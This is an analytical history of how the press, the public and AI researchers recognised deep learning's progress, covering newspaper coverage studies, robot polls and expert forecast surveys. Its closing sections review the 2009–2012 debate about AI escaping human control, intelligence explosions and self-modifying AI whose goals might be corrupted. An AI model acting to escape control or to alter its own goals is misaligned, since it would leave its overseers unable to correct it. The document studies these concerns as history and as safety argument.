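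People could use deep learning without having heard of it. According to Markoff's front-page article, Siri, Apple's voice assistant, already used it through Nuance's speech recognition service. Most Siri users had no reason to wonder how it recognised their words. If they noticed that it had become more accurate, they knew about the progress in one sense, but not that neural networks were behind it or that the same method had just won a contest in labelling photographs.

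Business readers apparently saw the effects of deep learning for years without knowing the cause. In *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life*, published in Fortune in September 2016, Parloff (2016) told readers that they had surely noticed great improvements in everyday technology over the past four years, then set out to explain the cause. His editors evidently thought that deep learning would still be news to many of them, almost four years after the 2012 ImageNet results were presented in Florence.

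### Thirty years of the New York Times

Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to measure how much attention AI received overall, which individual articles can't show. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they collected everything the Times published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than three million articles.

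They split the articles into paragraphs and kept the more than 8,000 that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the website that Li had used for ImageNet, 15 cents to read a paragraph and answer questions about it. Three workers rated each paragraph on two five-point scales, one for how relevant it was to AI and one for how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a prepared list appeared in it. The hopes included better healthcare and education, and the concerns included job losses, military uses, loss of control over AI, and a lack of progress in the field.

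The raters agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern as present if at least one of the three raters ticked its box. They chose this threshold after testing the options on one concern, military uses. When one tick was enough, 81% of the labelled paragraphs really expressed the concern. Requiring two ticks made every label correct but missed 41% of the genuine cases, and requiring all three missed 82%.

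That choice makes sense for rare topics, but roughly one label in five may be wrong. It may also miss more genuine cases than the researchers could tell, because they looked for them only among paragraphs that at least one of the three raters had ticked.

Fast and Horvitz measured attention by the share of Times articles each year that had at least one relevant paragraph. The share fell after 1987, when the AI industry went into a slump, reached its lowest point in 1995, and began to rise steeply in late 2009. In a summary for HackerNoon, Fast wrote that the share in 2016 was more than four times the share in 2009. AI was still a small subject. Even if each of the roughly 8,000 relevant paragraphs had come from a different article, fewer than three in a thousand articles over the thirty years would have contained one.

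Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, including the years after 2009. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s, though the raters found only 231 mentions in thirty years. Concern about AI's effect on jobs also increased sharply. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988 and then declined. They increased slightly in recent years, but many of the articles behind that increase referred to past disappointments.

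### Why did coverage rise in 2009?

The rise in newspaper coverage of AI began almost three years before the ImageNet result and two and a half years before the cat story, which counts against the idea that deep learning prompted it. Fast and Horvitz call the cause "unclear". They note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks in language and perception, and a front-page article about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had discussed whether to limit some AI research. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he was well placed to remember the article and perhaps inclined to think it important.

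The revival of neural networks probably doesn't explain why coverage began to rise. Fortner was writing about speech recognition, and he still hadn't heard of the speech results in May 2010. Journalists would have had to know about them months before he did and then write about AI without mentioning them. Neural networks may well have kept the coverage growing after 2012.

The Asilomar article alone can't account for several years of growth, even though it came at the right time, unless it persuaded editors to commission more. The Times's own subject labels offer a better clue. Fast and Horvitz looked for labels that were unusually common on articles about AI. Their sample includes voice recognition systems, search engines and GPS for 2005 to 2009, and driverless vehicles, start-ups, cloud computing, quantum computing, computer vision and "doomsday" for 2010 to 2015. Of the later labels,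 only computer vision is closely connected to the ImageNet result. Much of the growth probably came from coverage of products that readers could buy or imagine buying, and of arguments about jobs and danger.

Journalists may also have changed their vocabulary. If reporters began to write "artificial intelligence" where they once wrote "smart software", the count would rise even if they covered the same subjects. Fast and Horvitz selected paragraphs by the words in them, so they couldn't distinguish a change in vocabulary from a change in coverage.

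This method also missed paragraphs that mentioned only "machine learning", "neural networks" or "deep learning". Two of Markoff's three articles from 2012 qualify. The front-page one calls deep learning "an artificial intelligence technique" in its first sentence, and the one about ImageNet refers in passing to "designers of artificial intelligence and robots". The cat story, the best-known early newspaper article about deep learning, contains none of the three search terms, so it is not in the data. The Times also prints "AI" with full stops, as in "A.I. winter", and Fast and Horvitz don't explain whether their search allowed for that.

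The missing articles don't explain why the rise began in 2009. Most of them would have appeared after 2012, so including them would only make the later part of the rise steeper. But their absence means the graph can't show when the press discovered deep learning. A newspaper could have published many articles about neural networks without affecting the graph, which could also rise because of coverage of household robots.

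### What the polls asked

Fast and Horvitz treated the Times as a stand-in for public opinion because no poll went back nearly as far. To check their finding that fears of losing control of AI had become more common, they trained a program on the rated Times paragraphs to recognise such fears, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The fears became more common there too. This is some evidence that the trend wasn't peculiar to one newspaper, but people who discuss artificial intelligence on Reddit aren't typical of the public either.

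The largest early poll was about robots. According to the European Commission's *Eurobarometer 77.1* (2013), interviewers questioned 26,751 people aged 15 and over in the 27 EU countries between 25 February and 12 March 2012. According to Gnambs and Appel in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, interviewers first explained that a robot was a machine that could help people with everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction", such as a factory co-worker, a robot cleaner or a rescue machine. They then asked whether people had a very positive, fairly positive, fairly negative or very negative view of robots.

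Seventy per cent of respondents had a positive view of robots. European Sources Online reports that the figure was 88% among people with some personal experience of robots and 68% among those without, which implies that only about one person in ten had such experience. Most people were therefore judging robots from films, the news or the interviewer's description. That description may have made their answers more favourable, since it mentioned rescue work but not redundancy. Even so, Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) describes widespread concern that robots would take people's jobs.

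The Commission repeated the survey in December 2014 and March 2017, and Gnambs and Appel compared the results. Scores in this table run from 0 to 9, and higher is more favourable. The first row combines the question about people's general view with two others, on whether robots help people and whether they are needed for hard or dangerous jobs.

| Average score | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
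|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Having a robot assist you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Having a robot operate on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Having robots look after elderly or infirm people | Not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | Not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

People's general view of robots became a little less favourable. The clearest change was in attitudes to robots at work, where nearly all the fall came after 2014. Over the same years people became slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars, so they hadn't turned against machines in general. Gnambs and Appel suggest that people give more weight to a technology's drawbacks as it comes closer to their daily lives. The Times was also printing more about the threat to jobs by then, but the figures can't show whether newspapers made people worry or reported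 a worry they already had.

In Britain, a 2013 survey for Sciencewise, a programme for public discussion of science policy, found that 67% held a generally positive view of robots, but 90% would be uncomfortable with robots caring for their children or elderly parents. A later poll by the British Science Association found that 49% wanted robots to help look after elderly and disabled people. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* discusses whether this was progress, but cautions that the comparison is very rough. The wording alone might account for much of the gap, since it is easier to approve of robots helping elderly people in general than to accept them caring for one's own parents.

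The association's poll also led to the headline that one person in three thought AI was a threat to humanity. Fast and Horvitz date it to 2015 and cite it alongside a 2016 poll by the American television programme 60 Minutes. They write that the two polls support their findings, including the growth in fear. But they also acknowledge that such polls had not been repeated over time, and a single poll can't show that fear has grown. The Eurobarometer surveys had been repeated by then, but they covered only robots.

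The Times's coverage may also have been a poor guide to public opinion. Its optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by at least two to one. Gnambs and Appel cite a representative 2017 survey by Smith and Anderson in which about twice as many American adults expressed worry as enthusiasm about robots in the workplace. Although the two measures cover different subjects, they differ enough to suggest that counting newspaper articles is a weak substitute for asking people.

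No poll before 2012 measured what the public knew about deep learning. The 2012 Eurobarometer didn't either, and its interviews ended more than three months before Markoff's cat story. Its later rounds asked how people felt about robots, which would reveal little about whether they had heard of neural networks, since people could dislike the idea of a robot colleague whether or not they knew the term. The public's recognition lag therefore can't be calculated, although it is a fair guess that most people heard of the method years after the Times first described it.

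By 2016 Fast was worried that experts had become more sceptical about radical progress in the near future while the public had become more afraid of it. He wrote in his summary that this mismatch could lead to badly designed regulation. He offered no measurement of the experts' views, but as an example he quoted LeCun, who had said that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. If Fast was right, many people who knew little about neural networks expected more from AI than the specialists did.

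## Predictions about single tasks, and how they came out

Comparing the public's expectations with those of specialists doesn't show whose were more accurate. Forecasts of human-level AI can't either, since most of their dates are still decades away. Experts also necessarily lack a track record in predicting human-level AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, so it is hard to know how much weight their answers deserve.

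A dated prediction about a single task is a better test. A panel can estimate when a program will complete eight-hour software jobs 80% of the time, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and find out within a few years how far off it was. Such predictions also show which tasks a forecaster thinks are hard. Someone who expects a machine to fold shirts in 2020 and write a good essay in 2030 believes that folding shirts is easier for a computer than writing essays, and she can check that belief against which one machines manage first.

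A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Surveys usually report the date by which respondents think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Even if a forecaster were perfectly calibrated, only about half the events would happen by their dates. Judging her therefore takes a list of predictions, preferably one drawn up before the results were known.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with 35 in chess, according to the website Big Think. A program that looks four moves ahead must consider about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom found a way to search more selectively, which he called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many partly random games from the current position to the end, and spends more time on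 the first moves that tend to win.

Alan Levinovitz watched Coulom compete in March 2014 at the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo whose two finalists each play a human master. After Coulom's match, Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap, the extra stones that a weaker player receives at the start. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz's report appeared in Wired on 12 May, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014).

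It took about 19 months for a program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, did so in October 2015. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo* on 27 January, and in March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo still searched a tree of possible moves, but neural networks suggested which moves to examine and estimated who was winning.

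Coulom's predicted date was off by more than eight years. He knew the subject well, since he had invented the method that the best programs used. He probably based his prediction on how fast that method was improving, but the decisive help came from a different field. There had been some sign of this. Silver and Hassabis mention that in 2014 DeepMind's programs had learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the raw pixels.

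Coulom had said "maybe", but others made his answer sound firmer. Big Think wrote that "experts" put computer dominance in Go "at least" ten years away. Other specialists were more hopeful that summer. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), an article in the July issue of IEEE Spectrum, discussed how programs might use randomness to "finally master" the game.

As a warning, Levinovitz mentioned that in 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had made much the same ten-year prediction as Coulom. Hsu's date of 2017 was wrong by a year or two at most. The same estimate was accurate in 2007 but not in 2014, which suggests that "ten years" may have been a customary way of saying that a problem was hard and that people were making progress on it.

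### A president and a weighing scale

On 22 October 2012, ten days after the ImageNet workshop in Florence, Andrej Karpathy concluded in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) that "we are really, really far away". He was well placed to know about the ImageNet result, since he took his doctorate at Stanford under Fei-Fei Li, who had built ImageNet. His example was a photograph from August 2010 in which President Obama jokingly puts his toe on a scale while an aide weighs himself, as Eversberg (2024) explains in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*.

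Karpathy wrote that a computer would have to recognize that the scene is a hallway, that some of the "people" are reflections in three mirrors, and that one of the men is Obama. The joke also depends on knowing that a foot on a scale raises the reading, that the aide hasn't noticed, and that presidents don't usually behave like this. AlexNet could at best have named an object in the picture.

The essay was accurate about 2012, and others found much the same for several years afterwards. Bohannon (2014), in *Helping robots see the big picture* in Science, quoted the AI researcher D. Scott Phoenix, who ironically recommended that anyone who wanted to see the state of the art watch a video in which a sandwich-making robot drops a slice of bread on the toaster. Piekniewski (2016), in *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, tested two leading ImageNet networks on film he had taken in the street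 and in corridors, and concluded that vision was "NOT a solved problem". Larry Zitnick of Facebook, who led COCO, a widely used image collection, also thought there was far to go, as the title of LDV's *Computers Still Have a Long Way to Go on Visual Reasoning* indicates.

Some of the gap still closed quickly. For his doctorate, Karpathy worked on networks for images, networks for language and ways of combining the two. By May 2022, DeepMind listed image captioning among the routine abilities of a single network called Gato. Captioning is a much easier test than the one Karpathy had set, because "men in suits in a hallway" could correctly describe his photograph without explaining why it is funny. Chatbots that answer questions about pictures are now common, but his photograph has become a poor test for them because his own explanation of it has been online since 2012.

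Nothing has refuted the essay, because "really, really far" doesn't specify a date. Anyone who read it in 2012 as meaning many decades was adding their own estimate.

### The 2016 survey

The best set of dated predictions comes from a survey that Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran with colleagues in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The survey was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 (21%) replied. Unlike most people in the surveys before 2014, these researchers worked in the field that was changing fastest. Two-thirds said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first.

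Grace and colleagues asked when 32 milestones would become feasible, and described most of them in detail. For example, a laundry robot had to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. A history essay had to earn high grades at secondary school and get past plagiarism detectors.

Half the respondents named years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, as in the earlier surveys. The others gave the chance of success by certain fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves:

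F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person *i* assigns to success by year *t*, and *n* is the number of people who considered that milestone. The published date is the year F reaches 50%.

The two forms of the question should give the same result, but people asked about fixed years consistently give later dates. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

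On average, the respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. They expected AI to beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult, in three years and to win the World Series of Poker in 3.6 years. They expected translation as good as a fluent amateur's in 2024, a good school essay in 2026 and a bestselling book in 2049. They were most cautious about mathematical research, which they put more than 43 years away.

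### Were the experts "just right"?

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander compared these predictions with events in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, and judged them "just right". By his count, the experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and the outcome fell outside their 90% range in only one case, Angry Birds. He was most impressed that they had predicted machine-written school essays for 2023, the year he says machines reached that milestone.

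Grace and colleagues give 2026 as the predicted date for the essays, including in their abstract. Alexander apparently used a different summary of the same answers. He also credits the prediction to a panel of 352 experts, but each expert considered only a few of the milestones, and 42 considered the essays.

The verdict on the experts depends on how their forecasts are summarized. Alexander marks 11 milestones as reached. At least nine of these came earlier than the published dates, but only six came earlier than the dates in his table. Judged by the published dates, the experts look too cautious about most of the milestones reached by 2023.

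His own count is also uncertain. Going by the years in his first table, six milestones came early and eight came late or were overdue, if a miss of half a year counts. He lists two of the six, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as achieved in one table but not yet achieved in the next. Without those two, the experts were too cautious about four milestones and too hopeful about eight.

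A count made in 2023 is biased because a milestone predicted for 2026 could already have come early but couldn't yet be late. It is fairer to count only predictions whose dates had passed. By the published figures, these included Angry Birds, poker, laundry, the strategy game StarCraft, learning to sort long lists of numbers, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice. Machines managed poker and sorting more or less on time but hadn't managed the other four. Even a perfect forecaster would be expected to have only about three successes out of six, so two is no evidence of bias in either direction.

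Even those six results are not fully independent, since progress in one method can affect many tasks at once. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT alone with five of the milestones. If OpenAI had released it two years later, all five would have come later, and the experts of 2016 would have looked much less cautious.

"Just right" is therefore too generous, but Alexander is correct that the survey doesn't show experts generally failing to foresee progress. They were worse at predicting which tasks machines would master first. Programs answered open-ended questions, explained their moves in games and wrote simple Python code years before the published forecasts said they would. The experts also expected machines to master laundry and Angry Birds too early.

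### Tasks that took longer than expected

Some of the milestones may be overdue more from lack of effort than from lack of ability. Grace and colleagues asked when a task would be feasible, which they defined in a later round as something that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do within a year if it chose to. Alexander could record only what somebody had done. Beating the world's best Angry Birds player would earn a company little money, so it may have been feasible for years without anyone trying hard to do it.

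That excuse doesn't work for driving, because companies had every reason to try. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 2018 survey whose organisers asked about milestones that could plausibly arrive within three years. These milestones included "level four" cars, which need no human driver in certain places or conditions, by the end of 2019, and "level five" cars, which need none anywhere, by the end of 2021. No level-five car was on sale when 2021 ended. The organisers evidently thought such a car was close enough to ask about, though asking was not the same as predicting it would arrive.

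The researchers of 2016 were more careful, giving an even chance that by 2027 a machine could do a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply than a person. Estimates from those who had studied in North America, Europe and Asia differed by only about three years. Economists were debating the same question, partly because so many people drive for a living.

A driver has to deal with rare situations as well as common ones, and a mistake can kill somebody, whereas a program that writes a poor essay can try again. Folding laundry poses a milder version of the same problem, since every heap of clothes is different. In 2016 a researcher might reasonably have expected machines to fold shirts before they could write essays, because folding a shirt needs no education.

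### The later surveys

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and by Alexander's account the experts' predictions were much worse. The experts, who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences, predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. This was recognition lag in the strict sense. Alexander considers whether they suspected a trick when asked about a task already done. But they also predicted that the five milestones ChatGPT reached three months later were four to ten years away.

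Alexander's explanation is close to the one Muehlhauser gave for forecasts of human-level AI, which is that people name a number of years that sounds suitable. If so, the predicted dates should get a year later every year, whereas dates that people had really worked out shouldn't change. From 2016 to 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change and the full six years. The experts of 2016 may then have been partly lucky, because they gave a conventional five to ten years for tasks that happened to take about that long.

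A 2019 survey offers some support for this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares the answers of 49 people who responded in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could be chance. New respondents expected some tasks sooner than the 2016 group had, and gave 2034 for AI to write a bestselling book. Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 date for that task as 2059, while Grace and colleagues had published 2049 and Alexander has 2046, though all three figures come from the same survey.

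The predicted dates moved decisively only after ChatGPT. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Compared with 2022, the predicted dates were earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, and on average they moved one year earlier. The predicted date for HLMI, which these surveys define as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, moved 13 years earlier.

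The next survey took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts titled them *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The dates in the last row come from a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
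|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. If the experts of 2016 had been right about the pace of AI as a whole, later experts would have had little reason to change the date so much. The shift is evidence against extending Alexander's verdict on single tasks to forecasts about AI in general. It doesn't contradict his finding about the tasks themselves, because the predicted dates for those moved by only a year between 2022 and 2023.

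The last two columns differ by at least 56 years in every survey, though they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks. Many respondents therefore can't have had a settled view. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a single year and suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

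The respondents also changed from one survey to the next. Grace and colleagues drew respondents from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but found this made little difference to the answers. Only 10% of those invited in 2024 replied. Portfolio reports that the organisers thought staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. If those staff expect faster progress than academics do, including more of them would have given even earlier dates.

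### Why the famous misses mislead

The table compares some of these predictions with what happened. "Early" means that the event came before its predicted date. The survey dates are the ones Grace and colleagues published, where they gave them, and the outcomes for the survey tasks come from Alexander, as of 2023.

| Task | Who predicted it, and when | Predicted date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
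| Go without a handicap | Hsu, 2007 | About 2017 | 2015–16 | 1–2 years early |
| Go without a handicap | Coulom, March 2014 | About 2024 | October 2015 | 8–9 years early |
| Championship poker | 2016 survey | 2020 | 2019 | About 1 year early |
| Simple Python programs | 2016 survey | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years early |
| School history essay | 2016 survey | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years early |
| Folding laundry | 2016 survey | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1 year late |
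| Angry Birds | 2016 survey | 2019 | Not by 2023 | At least 4 years late |
| Championship poker | 2022 survey | 2027 | 2019 | 8 years early |

Coulom's remark is much better known than Hsu's, largely because of how journalists choose stories rather than because it was more typical. When a machine does something early, they write about it and look for somebody who had said it couldn't happen yet. They have no event to report when a predicted date passes and nothing happens, so no newspaper noted in 2019 that computers had failed to beat the world's best Angry Birds player.

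Early in 2016, the Discover article *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* predicted that computers would struggle to win a World Series of Poker bracelet "for a while, at least". Three years later, the poker program Pluribus played at that level. Few people quote the prediction, perhaps because three years could count as "a while".

Critics of AI make the opposite selection when they collect broken promises. Neither collection shows how often people were wrong, even if every example is accurate, because nobody has counted the predictions that turned out roughly right.

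The 32 milestones avoid this problem because Grace and colleagues chose them before anyone knew the results. But they still reflect what machine-learning researchers were thinking about in 2016. Eight concern games, and only three require a robot to handle objects or run. The experts would probably have looked too optimistic if the list had included more household chores, and too cautious if it had included more writing and programming.

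## 2009 to 2016: the debate about AI risk

In the early 2010s, the best-known people who worried that machines would escape human control took little interest in neural networks, even though their concern gave them an obvious reason to keep up with AI research. The leading AI researchers who examined this danger in 2009 thought it was remote, at a time when their field seemed to be moving slowly.

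Much of the argument concerned a possible intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine that can design a slightly better machine might set off a series of improvements so fast that people would have no time to correct a mistake in its goals.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who later studied the New York Times's coverage of AI, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, who was already working on deep learning. At least 19 of them, including Ng, met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

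The computer scientists chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of new methods for altering genes. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed how different the two situations were. The biologists faced rapid developments and had recently suspended some of their research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

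The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. Some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better, and the group saw value in research on how to check the behaviour of complex programs. It also suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

Horvitz and Selman didn't give that explanation. An online critic later complained of finding nothing from the panel that justified its position, which is a fair criticism of the interim report. The remark about slow progress comes closest to a reason. Slow progress suggests that people have time to prepare, but it isn't evidence that a very capable machine would be safe.

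The attempt to reassure the public also began badly. In July, before the interim report came out, the Times covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Some panel members were worried, but mostly about nearer problems, such as criminals using AI to write better computer viruses.

The panel was not late. When it met, Hinton had not yet spent his summer at Microsoft, Horvitz's employer, and Fei-Fei Li had not yet presented ImageNet. The panel gave no dates, so no forecast error can be calculated. Its advice has aged worse than its description of the field, because the members recommended reassurance when progress was slow but about to speed up.

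### Kruel's question about extinction

In email interviews in 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel asked when human-level AI would arrive and how likely "badly done" AI was to wipe out humanity. By "badly done" he meant a human-level AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe, which probably describes most self-modifying AIs that anyone would build.

AI Impacts concludes that most of those who answered found extinction implausible, and quotes what it calls an arbitrary selection of replies. Brandon Rohrer put the chance below 1%, Peter Gacs near 1% and Tim Finin at 0.001. Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea "ludicrous". J. Storrs Hall could imagine it only if one military built the AI into a doomsday device and another called its bluff. The exception was Michael Dyer, who was certain that machines would replace people as the dominant power. He thought humanity would survive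 only if "our robot masters" decided to keep some of us around.

Kruel's interviewees mostly gave early dates for human-level AI, so they can't have dismissed the danger mainly because they thought such machines were centuries away. Kevin Korb, for example, thought that if people could build such an AI at all, they had every prospect of building one that behaved reasonably. One interviewee did mention timing, saying he expected people to remain better than machines at causing human extinction for the rest of his lifetime.

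### Selman's account of the change

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had felt no great urgency. They found the warnings about risk, which came from outside AI, alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Since then, Selman wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", and progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

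Selman gave several reasons, but the main one was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. This also mattered to researchers outside computer vision, who had written programs for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that somebody would supply a description of the scene. A planner could work out the steps for fetching a cup from a table, but the robot couldn't find the cup. Selman gave the example of Stanley, Sebastian Thrun's self-driving car of 2005, which he said drove around "blind". Once a neural network could supply the description, robots could use decades of work on planning.

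Selman thought perception had been holding the other methods back, which helps explain why a better score on ImageNet could change opinions about AI as a whole.

He also thought deep learning supported what he called the "hardware hypothesis", which he credited to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Like Hinton, he believed neural networks had mainly lacked data and computing power, not new ideas. In an aside, he noted that nobody had predicted their success. He gave some credit to other things, including data labelled by large numbers of people online, engineering teams like the one behind IBM's Watson, and investment by Google, Facebook and Baidu.

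Selman was unusually well placed to compare the two moods because he had co-chaired the panel. But he gave an impression rather than a count, and "a good fraction" could mean a fifth or a half. By his account, more researchers now thought that human-level AI was approaching, but they had no consensus on what to do about it. The biologists in 1975 could contain their experiments in secure laboratories, while Selman thought it would be much harder to restrict something like face recognition, which already existed.

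### Did slow progress make concern look premature?

Selman's slides are the best evidence for this claim. If researchers became more concerned when machine perception improved, its earlier failure had presumably helped keep them calm. Ridicule was also common. In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame "many laugh off such discussion".

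The Singularity Institute, a small Californian charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the objection directly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) included a section titled "Is Concern Premature?" The institute admitted that nobody knew how to build a human-level AI and that it couldn't be confident of one within a few decades. It argued that early researchers had badly underestimated the difficulty, but that this didn't mean the field would always fail. The field now had better learning algorithms, faster hardware, enormous data sets and more money. Since the stakes were high and the date unknown, the institute thought it best to allow for such an AI coming fairly soon.

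Two years later, Hinton's students combined data, hardware and learning algorithms. The institute had therefore listed the right factors, but only as general reasons why AI might advance. It did not predict that neural networks would be the method to benefit.

Karnofsky's objections show that timing wasn't always decisive. In a long 2012 critique of the institute, he listed several lesser doubts, including that advanced AI might be too far off to matter. He wrote that if those had been his only doubts, he would have found the institute's case strong. Kruel's interviewees expected AI fairly soon but mostly weren't worried. Slow progress made the question easy to postpone and probably kept many researchers from looking at the arguments, but those who did look often rejected them for reasons other than timing.

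### What the institute thought of neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had discussed neural networks in a blog post in November 2008. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, summarises the post as an argument that logical AI and neural networks were two designs out of many, and that people were wrong to treat them as opposing sides. Yudkowsky explained backpropagation correctly and granted that it worked well on many practical problems. He was annoyed that people still presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea, even though they had failed for decades to produce real intelligence. He expected no more from the older logical systems.

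This was a common opinion in 2008, when few of the results described so far existed. But the summary appeared on LessWrong on 29 October 2012, 17 days after the Florence workshop. It was meant to start a new discussion of the 2008 post, and nobody commented. Most of the site's readers had probably not heard of the ImageNet result, though they may also have stayed silent because they had nothing to add to a four-year-old argument.

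At the institute, Yudkowsky and his colleagues instead wanted to create "Friendly AI", AI with benevolent goals that stay the same as it improves itself. They compared it to Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that made him want to. An AI that started with good goals should likewise avoid changing them, provided it could correctly predict the effects of rewriting its own code.

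The difficulty is that it might rewrite its code a million times, and a single bad change could be disastrous. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are harmless is then

(1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.37

so a process that looks extremely reliable at each step fails nearly two times in three. Testing can't easily establish much better odds than one in a million. A mathematical proof could in principle cover every change at once, which is why the institute wanted guarantees about what an AI was trying to do.

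It therefore encouraged work on programs that people could reason about formally. One example was the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Other suggestions were decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and the emulation of human brains. Trained neural networks are poorly suited to formal reasoning because their behaviour depends on millions of weights, none of which specifies a goal, so a proof has no obvious starting point.

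### Karnofsky's tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky argued that the institute was preparing for the wrong kind of machine. He started from the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can reject. He called Google Maps a tool because it has no goal of its own and no reason to trick anyone.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by using their data to work out which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then shows people its answer and how it got there, while the agent carries out the action. Since programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, Karnofsky saw no reason to assume that advanced AI would be an agent. A powerful tool might even help people work out how to make agents safe, and they could test its suggestions before relying on them.

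Karnofsky thought the institute's plan was extremely dangerous. Even if it designed an AI to be Friendly and a hundred of the world's most qualified people checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant. Some of the work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

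Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

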